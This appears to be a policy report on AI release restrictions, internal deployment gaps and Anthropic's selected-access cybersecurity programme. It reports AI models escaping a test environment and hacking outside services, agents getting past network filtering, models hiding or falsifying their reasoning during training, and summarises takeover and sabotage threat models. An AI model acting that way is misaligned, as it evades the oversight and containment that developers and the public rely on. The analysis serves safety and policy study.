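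There is some evidence that American chip controls have had this effect on open AI. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major American policy announcements, copying of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 per week for American projects. The timing fits the idea that restriction encourages substitutes, but China was already promoting open-source software before the strictest controls, and developers can copy code without using the model. The controls also restricted chips, not access to finished models.

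Commey assumes that criminals and defenders find their substitutes independently. This creates a different problem when the substitute is an open-weight release, which becomes available to both groups on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, the difference between the groups will depend mainly on who can put the released model to use faster.

### Who gains from the delay

Commey uses the model to ask whom a restriction holds back, comparing access that the developer controls with release (publishing the weights for anyone to download).

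Proposition 1 concerns how long each group has the capability under a permanent restriction. Commey gives less weight to access in the distant future, using a discount rate ρ. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ can expect to have this fraction of the discounted access time it would have had with immediate release:

λ ÷ (λ + ρ)

With Commey's ρ of 0.35 a year, the fraction is 0.95 ÷ 1.30 = 73% for capable adversaries and 0.70 ÷ 1.05 = 67% for defenders. The fraction rises with λ at any discount rate, so restriction gives a relative advantage to whichever group finds substitutes faster. Capable adversaries may well be faster because they can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while volunteers who maintain free software usually can't.

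Proposition 2 asks how much release would add to each group's capability by a given date. If the model's usefulness to the group is q, the expected gain is

q × e^(−λt),

which is the usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. The table sets q to 1 for everyone and t to one year.

| Group | Rate of finding substitutes, per year | Chance of a substitute after one year | Gain from release |
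|---|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual wrongdoers | About 0 | About 0% | About 1.00 |

Release adds more to the defenders than to the capable adversaries, since more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. But this difference depends on how useful the model is to each group and how fast each group finds substitutes. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which narrows the gap, with gains of 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. After one year, the order reverses if the model is more than about 28% more useful to adversaries. With equal usefulness, it also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. For example, at substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders.

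Commey stresses that neither proposition shows that release is better. Both concern access to a capability rather than its effects, and the adversaries' smaller gain could do more damage than the defenders' larger gain prevents. A defender who uses the model to find a flaw must still write a fix, test it and get people to install it. Casual wrongdoers, who have no other route to the capability, gain almost all of the model's usefulness from a release, which also can't be undone.

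Commey compared the total benefits and harms of four policies, from controlled access to publishing the weights with few safeguards, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions and rose to 32% when he widened it. Because the share depends on the range chosen, it is not an estimate of how likely controlled access is to be the best policy.

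In this model, the case for restriction depends more on how much harm casual users would do than on how quickly sophisticated adversaries get around it. Controlled access won 38% of the cases with the most casual misuse and 2.5% of those with the least. It won 25% of the cases in which adversaries found substitutes most slowly and 13% of those in which they found them fastest.

### A lab already has the model

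When a lab decides not to release a model, its staff can still use it, whereas a bank that turns down a mortgage application has not made a loan. The staff would probably have used the model whether or not the lab released it. Internal use therefore isn't necessarily displaced public use, and most of it belongs in the baseline that is subtracted when calculating a leakage rate. Buchak and colleagues' estimate that regulation accounts for roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth can't be applied to AI either, because it describes lenders competing for the same borrowers.

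Labs did a lot of work out of public view before the restrictions of 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Companies also train some models that they never release.

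A restriction could still increase internal use, because a company barred from serving customers could use the freed chips for its own research. Only this extra use would count as displacement.

Restrictions are therefore less likely to drive AI use into the labs than the banking comparison suggests, but the lack of observability is harder to fix. When a bank cuts back and no other lender steps in, the risky loan is never made. If nobody finds a substitute for an unreleased model, the leakage rate is zero, yet the company may still be using the model every day with very little outside scrutiny. Lifting the restriction would let outsiders test the model, but not see how the company uses it internally.

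### Building a rival costs far more

A new mortgage lender needs little money compared with a leading AI company. ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA announces updated eligibility standards for GSE sellers, servicers* (2022) reported that firms selling loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would need a net worth of $2.5 million, plus an amount that depends on the loans they service. By contrast, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

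Few companies can spend on that scale, so a restriction on the leading labs is unlikely to bring in many new competitors the way the rules on banks did. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI.

Catching up may be much cheaper than leading. Denain and Wu found that two Chinese developers spent a small fraction of OpenAI's 2024 figure on research computing in recent twelve-month periods: Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million. If followers can skip many failed experiments because the leader has already shown what works, they should spend a larger share of their research budgets on final training. MiniMax spent 23% on it, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai spent only 12%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

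Some of this catching up depends on access to the leader's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to distil it. A lab that withholds its newest model also withholds the outputs a rival would copy. Access restrictions can therefore slow the arrival of substitutes even as they increase demand for them. Shadow banks faced no such obstacle, since they did not need the banks' loans to make their own.

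### Weights can be copied and loans cannot

A lender that has lent $300,000 to one family must find another $300,000 for the next, which limits how quickly unregulated lenders can replace regulated ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, though, millions of people can copy them at almost no extra cost. One company's decision to publish could therefore offset a restriction for users around the world, even if the model cost billions to build.

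Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent in encryption. American export law treated it as a weapon in the 1990s, so companies could not freely sell strong versions abroad. The knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and free software. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

The comparison with encryption works better for small AI models than for the strongest ones. Encryption runs on an ordinary computer, but Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. A small hospital could hardly use a model that needs this much hardware, even if the model is free. However, the smaller of the two open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025 runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. Hardware will therefore limit leakage most for the most capable models, at least until someone produces a smaller version that can do the same work.

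Copying also makes displacement harder to reverse. A government that regrets a lending rule can repeal it or extend it to shadow banks, and the market can adjust as borrowers repay old loans and take out new ones. Weights on private computers stay there after a rule is repealed, and users can improve them. Jin and colleagues found that the best user-modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the developers' original releases on standard tests. Small models, which are also the easiest to run on a private machine, improved most.

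## Do limits on release keep the strongest models in use only inside the labs?

A lab's own staff usually use a new model before anyone else does. This creates an internal-public gap, the difference between the best model a lab uses itself and the best it offers the public, which existed before anyone restricted access to frontier models. A restriction can widen the gap by delaying or preventing a release. Whether that makes anyone safer depends largely on what the lab does with the model in the meantime.

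### The record so far

Anthropic's record is the most complete. The company let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026) 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave access only to selected partners, who were to use the model to secure software. On 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

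However, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, and Mythos Preview was still not public in late June. The 105 days therefore measure how long the public waited for a model with roughly the same capability.

OpenAI has published fewer dates. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives 7 August as the day the company decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gives 3 September as the public release date. OpenAI therefore had the model for at least 27 days before the public did, and probably much longer, since training had begun before 7 August.

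In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. OpenAI may have kept using GPT-6.1 internally or stopped using it, so the cancelled release alone is not evidence of internal deployment.

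| Model | Earliest known internal date | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Claude Fable 5 | 24 February 2026 (first staff use) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 (OpenAI's finding about hacking ability) | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September 2026 | Cancelled | No end date |

Gaps of this length have occurred before. The AI Frontiers commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) says that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. At the time, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level at a leading mathematics competition but was still months from release.

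Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released one version in June 2024 and an improved one in October, so the lag from training to release was two to five months if he meant the first version and six to nine if he meant the second. The lag from first internal use would have been shorter, because staff can't make much use of a model until its training is well advanced. Even so, the three and a half months between Mythos Preview's internal debut and Fable 5 are not clearly longer than the lag before the restrictions of 2026.

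No systematic estimate of the gap seems to exist. The closest thing is miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which an AI model did most of the research. It covers how long outside testers had each model before release, which is only a minimum for how long the lab had it, and it omits models with no disclosed testing period. Epoch AI can estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones because outsiders can test both kinds, but outsiders can't test a model that a lab keeps to itself.

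A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in capability, which depends on how fast models improve. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag of the best open-weight models amounts to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That suggests a pace of roughly 2 points a month. At that pace, a lag of three and a half months amounts to 7 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would be 14 points. The public could therefore fall further behind even if a lab released its models as promptly as ever.

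### Why the labs held these models back

Safety testing accounts for part of every gap, and much of that testing would happen even without restrictions on release. The first 42 days of the Mythos record probably fall into this category, because Anthropic was still developing the model and was unlikely to sell an early version to the public in February.

For the next 63 days, from 7 April to 9 June, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability, although its safety policy did not require this. If Anthropic would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 7 April, this decision accounts for 63 of the 105 days. The true figure could be lower, since a model for the general public may need more preparation than one for a few dozen partners.

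GPT-5.6 Sol, which was initially limited to government-approved customers, is the clearest case of government causing a gap between internal and public use. Without a date for its first internal use, however, we can't calculate how much of the total gap the government caused. The June export-control order on Anthropic's models reopened a gap that Fable 5 had just narrowed.

Commercial motives can keep a system internal indefinitely. AI Frontiers gives the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own private data and reserved for its engineers. The commentary also suggests that a company has little reason to sell rivals a tool that speeds up its own research. The incentive to keep such a tool internal grows as models get better at research, with or without a government restriction.

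Computing cost is harder to assess from outside. A model that needs many chips for each answer may be worth running for a thousand researchers but not for millions of subscribers. Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions to Kimi K3 shows that a chip shortage can limit access even when a developer wants customers. OpenAI gave only safety reasons for delaying Astra, but a company short of chips loses less by delaying a release because it could serve fewer customers anyway.

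None of this is good evidence that restrictions moved work into the labs. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the company decided who else could have it. The online post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic reported that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom to act and less human involvement than it gave earlier models. Anthropic attributed this to the model's reliability.

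### Models that may never come out

By November 2026, some people inside the labs were discussing whether to stop releasing their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. According to these sources, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

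Some of the employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to use future frontier models only internally, perhaps while selling science or business products that give customers some of the benefit.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But some of what unreleased models can do is on public record. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Outsiders could check the mathematics without access to the models.

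Two of the reported problems could prevent further testing from clearing a model for release. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at a task, can also reward it for getting around the rules. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. If so, a lab could hold a model back for months of testing and still not know whether it was safe. The model would then remain in internal use only, even though no one had chosen that policy.

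### The argument against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay by a staff member of the AI Futures Project, opposes keeping the strongest models in use only inside the labs. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. The essay is mainly about two dangers: an AI system taking control for purposes no human shares, and a small group of people using AI to take control for themselves.

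1. A lab first uses a new model internally, where it helps with AI research and so helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The lab then releases the successor. If the successor is able to take control and has goals that lead it to do so, the catastrophe happens at this point. Otherwise the lab puts it to work on research, and the cycle starts again.
3. The successor's goals depend on the model that did the research. Once a lab has handed all its research to a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, later models are likely to be misaligned too. The same goes for a model that serves only a few people.
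4. By the time a model that could take control is ready for release, it is probably too late to intervene.
5. A delay that applies only to release leaves the internal research running. It therefore widens the internal-public gap and does little about the main danger.

The essay's tentative conclusion is that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use.

The *AI 2027* scenario illustrates the third and fourth steps. In it, a model called Agent-4 takes over AI research entirely in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Humanity dies in 2030, but the last good chance to prevent that comes years earlier, while Agent-4 is doing research inside the company.

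In this argument, the wider gap also leaves politicians and the public unable to respond to abilities they have never seen. Outside researchers have weaker models to study and work with, and the few people who control the strongest models gain power over everyone else. The author guesses that giving selected outsiders access would preserve only a small part of the benefit.

Much depends on the fourth step. If a lab could reliably recognise a dangerous model and refuse to release it, delaying release would still work as a last safeguard. The author concedes that keeping a model internal provides some protection, because it would need to be more capable to take control from inside a company than after a public release, but doubts that this protection would last. A dangerous model might appear safe in tests, or influence the people deciding on its release. Competition would push the company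 to sell it. The model might also escape, or thieves might steal its weights.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a small piece of evidence on the other side. Despite strong competition, the company gave up a planned release after its tests found a problem. But that model was presumably far from being able to take control of anything, and a test that catches a problem in an ordinary model may miss it in one that is better at hiding its behaviour. The reports of misleading reasoning in Mills's article make this worry more concrete.

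The third step also needs support, because a lab could in principle correct a successor's goals even if a misaligned model had helped to build it. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers created models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved under specific conditions, which shows that tests can miss a hidden flaw. But the researchers deliberately put the flaw there, so the experiment does not show that a model would pass its goals on to the next by itself.

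The fifth step depends on a lab being able to keep developing at the same speed without selling its best model. That may be possible for a few months, but over a longer period, a lab with computing bills as large as Anthropic's needs customers or investors to pay them. A long delay could therefore slow research by cutting revenue, although it would also free some chips for research.

### Misuse and rivals' research

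Public release also gives the model to criminals. The essay's author thought that models at the level of Mythos posed little risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. In the author's view, delaying the first models that could enable a catastrophe probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, because gradual releases teach society about the risks and let more defenders prepare. In the long term, the author thinks delay is probably harmful, because what matters most then is how well society has handled the whole transition to very powerful AI.

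The balance may also differ between biology and hacking. A biological weapon is probably harder to defend against than a cyberattack, but a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous biological requests without denying much to defenders. In security work, an attacker and someone trying to fix a flaw may make the same request.

A deliberately large gap might be the best policy against misuse. AI Frontiers calls the time between internal use and release a possible "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use the new model to fix flaws before attackers get anything comparable. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that this could work if labs kept defenders well ahead and never let public models push the frontier, but objects that it would be expensive and take a lot of discipline. If a lab later released a much stronger model all at once, society could be worse prepared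 than after a series of smaller steps.

According to the author, the biggest downside of public release is plausibly that it helps rivals' research. Competitors can use a public model in their own research or distil it. This speeds up AI development as a whole and reduces the leading lab's advantage, which may leave the leader less time for safety work. The author still thinks the benefits of release outweigh this downside, but doesn't estimate either. A developer could try to block the use of its public model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do.

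Another reply is that a rule on public release may be politically easier to pass than a rule on internal work, and might prepare the way for one. The essay calls this "very possible" and asks only that people who support release delays for this reason admit it, at least to themselves.

### Harm before release

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, had already criticised the focus on release in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It compares testing before release with crash tests for cars. Crash tests make sense because a car harms people mainly once customers drive it, but a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still in the lab.

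METR describes several ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the weights. Employees could misuse the model in secret. A model with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company, possibly during training. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. Taking a model off the market ends customers' misuse of it, and stopping internal use ends the risks from that use, but a thief can still steal the weights from storage.

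METR called testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient, and recommended that labs also test earlier, monitor internal use and tell the public how they manage the risks. It did not conclude that labs should release models sooner, so a reader can accept its whole case and still support release delays. The argument in *Beware delaying public deployment* depends on the additional claim that the delays do more harm than good.

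Events in July 2026 supported METR's point. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. No customer had asked for this, and limits on public release could not have prevented it.

The attack also showed that internal use can be less safe than public use. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI's production safeguards, the protections on models it sells to customers, would have prevented the attack. OpenAI later built a test that imitated the conditions of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without those safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. This result is weak evidence about how Astra would behave in a situation nobody had anticipated, because the test was OpenAI's own and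 came after the company had trained Astra to respect security restrictions more closely.

Anthropic responded to the idea of internal-only models much as METR did. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security.

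### Limits that also reach internal work

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by restricting its own research. It first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced this on 18 August, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July.

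Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, six days before Astra's release. Parts of both Astra's development and its release had been delayed, the combination that *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends.

Some of the new limits outlasted the pause. OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including inside the company. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. OpenAI said the work had caused great cost and delay to its frontier research.

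Anthropic did not follow OpenAI at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that only days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. Any lab that voluntarily limits its internal work puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitor keeps going.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network's filtering and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools.

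As Condon reported, OpenAI announced this second, wider pause around 25 September. The company had resumed frontier training by 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) confirms that internal use of the most advanced models also resumed. The pause had therefore stopped training and internal use that a limit on public release would have allowed to continue. It lasted at most about four weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it. The company told Condon that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

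Delaying a model's release lengthens the time it is used only inside the lab, unless internal use is delayed too. Suppose a lab starts using a model on day 40 and plans to release it on day 100. A rule that delays only the release by 30 days increases the gap from 60 days to 90, so the lab's researchers have the model to themselves for an extra month. If the rule also delays internal use by 30 days, the lab starts on day 70 and releases on day 130. The gap is still 60 days, and there are 30 more days to find problems before the model helps to build its successor.

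Several proposals would make the internal delay compulsory. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published during the September pause, says that labs should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait, which would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. A lab would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model's weights. Until the wait ended, the lab could continue training that version but could otherwise use it only for safety testing.

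The proposal does not restrict training, for two reasons. If a lab had to wait after each version before it could continue training, it would have an incentive to submit fewer versions for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the wait, so capability might jump once training resumed.

The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter rule, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. A lab could then sell a three-month-old model to the public while its own researchers had to use an older one, which would reverse the internal-public gap for AI research.

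annawang's shortest wait would change much less. Ten days is ten times as long as the review that Anthropic gave the early version of Mythos Preview. But if the wait had begun on 24 February, Anthropic's staff could still have started using the model on 6 March, 95 days before the public got Fable 5.

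## What can outsiders see when access goes only to selected partners?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public while about 50 organisations used it to look for security flaws. Under this selected access, the developer knows who its few customers are and why they want the model, but outsiders depend on what the developer and those customers choose to publish.

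### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 7 April, Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement does not name them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

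Anthropic first reported results after 45 days, in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. For example, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed or how many each partner had found.

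Some of this secrecy is justified, because the details of a flaw would help attackers. Security researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing one, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. Until then, outsiders have to trust the partners' total.

Researchers learned a lot about Mythos Preview itself. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Independent researchers without access could not repeat those tests.

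On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Quartz (2026) reported that the company declined to name them. The involvement of public bodies also came out through the press, with SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) citing a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were given access.

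### One model with two levels of access

A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its partners. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards.

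The split let outside researchers study most of what the model could do. But they couldn't examine its hacking ability, the main reason for restricting Mythos, because Fable routes hacking requests to another model.

In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the highest tier of a larger scheme with published entry rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, with fewer safeguards at each higher tier.

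| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

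Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so American officials learn who wants the least restricted version and why. The public can read the criteria, but the programme's page does not list who has met them.

### What Anthropic can monitor

An organisation that applies must give its legal name and registration number and describe its security work. In the upper two tiers, only members of the team named in the application may use the model. Anthropic can therefore compare a customer's requests to the model with the work described in its application, which is much harder to do with millions of anonymous subscribers.

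The 30-day record of prompts and outputs also helps. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, each of which may look harmless alone, in the hope that one works. When the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved staff can read the conversation, and a tamper-proof log records their access.

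Even Anthropic's view has gaps. The retention rule took effect on 9 June, and the April announcement does not describe what Anthropic logged during the first two months of Glasswing. Some organisations also have an exemption that lets them use the verification programme internally with no data retained. Automated checks still run on their requests, but Anthropic can't search past requests for patterns. A vetted company may therefore leave less of a record than someone with an ordinary Claude subscription.

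Security firms can also get permission to use the model on behalf of their own clients. The clients receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed and never use the model directly. Even if Anthropic published a list of approved firms, it would omit many organisations whose systems the model had worked on.

A small customer base makes monitoring easier for the provider but harder for everyone else, because fewer users can report strange failures and few of them have a reason to publish tests.

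### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was much shorter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to restrict the model. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch.

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. About 20 companies took part, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) does not name the partners. It says only that the company had told the government about their participation, which leaves it unclear whether officials could reject anyone.

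For higher-risk requests, OpenAI's systems could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. A flagged request could also lead to a review of other conversations on the same account. OpenAI wanted the partners to tell it whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, but its post does not mention any reports they would have to publish. OpenAI gave outside researchers a preliminary system card and promised more test results at the general release.

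That release came on 9 July (Polinder, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*), so outsiders waited 13 days to test the model themselves. OpenAI still argued that the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

### How likely is a head start?

The main argument for selected access is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. According to Commey, this works only if selected defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Fixes deployed after either event are too late for an exclusive head start, though they may still prevent later attacks.

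Let μ be the rate at which defenders complete their work, so that they need 1/μ years on average. As before, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. The window between selected access and public release lasts τ years. If the two groups' waiting times are independent, the probability of a head start is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes within the window. Suppose defenders need three months on average, so μ is 4 a year, and λ is Commey's baseline of 0.95. With a three-month window, τ is 0.25 and the probability is

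4 ÷ 4.95 × (1 − e^(−4.95 × 0.25)) = 0.81 × 0.71 = 57%.

The table shows how this changes with the defenders' speed and the window's length. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, which corresponds to an average time of 4.8 months.

| Average time defenders need | Three-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 80% |
| 4.8 months | 42% | 70% |
| 12 months | 20% | 44% |

In a short window, slow defenders are a bigger problem than fast adversaries. A defender who needs three months on average would finish within three months only 63% of the time, even if no adversary could ever find a substitute. Cutting off adversaries' routes to the model can therefore raise a defender's chance of finishing in time from 57% to at most 63%, while doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to 80%.

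The actual window was close to three months. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, an academic test of writing exploits, the model was competitive with Mythos Preview. Sol became generally available 93 days after Glasswing launched. The end of the window is less clear because Sol and Fable have safeguards, and an attacker who can't get past them doesn't have the full capability. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without such safeguards.

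Commey's simulations also support a temporary window more strongly than permanent control. Giving defenders early access and then releasing the weights was the best of his four policies in 31% of the combinations he tried, compared with 18% for controlled access. However, the model leaves out the possibility that the selected defenders leak the capability.

### How many flaws have been fixed?

The most detailed public record covers flaws that Anthropic found by scanning open-source software, whose code anyone can read. In May, a post on the Openwall security mailing list quoted the first totals from Anthropic's public dashboard (Openwall, 2026). Anthropic (2026) later updated those totals.

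| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The May count of possible flaws comes from the Glasswing update and covers only Mythos Preview, while the November figures include other Claude models. In both months, Anthropic had found far more flaws than people could check and fix. It said some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

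These totals allow a rough test of the assumption that defenders need three months on average to patch a flaw. By 2 November, at least 164 days had passed since Anthropic reported the 1,596 flaws in the May total. At that pace, maintainers should have fixed about 83% of them. They had patched only 629 flaws in total, which would be 39% of the May batch even if every patched flaw came from it. That implies an average patch time of about 11 months, which gives a head-start probability of about 22% with a three-month window.

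The real average could be shorter, because Anthropic misses some patches and later removed duplicates from its count of reports. It could also be longer, since many of the 629 probably came from later reports, and users still have to install a patch after a maintainer publishes it.

Companies that fix their own code seem to patch flaws faster. Mozilla had already fixed its 271 flaws when Anthropic published the May update, and a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. So Glasswing probably gave its large partners a useful head start, while much of the open-source software that other people depend on remained unpatched.

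### Can outsiders check the record?

Anthropic publishes a ledger so that outsiders can check its findings about flaws in open-source software without seeing dangerous details too early. For each flaw, it posts a hash of the description. When it later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A matching hash doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the date beside it comes from the company's own records. Outsiders also can't use the ledger to detect findings that Anthropic never entered.

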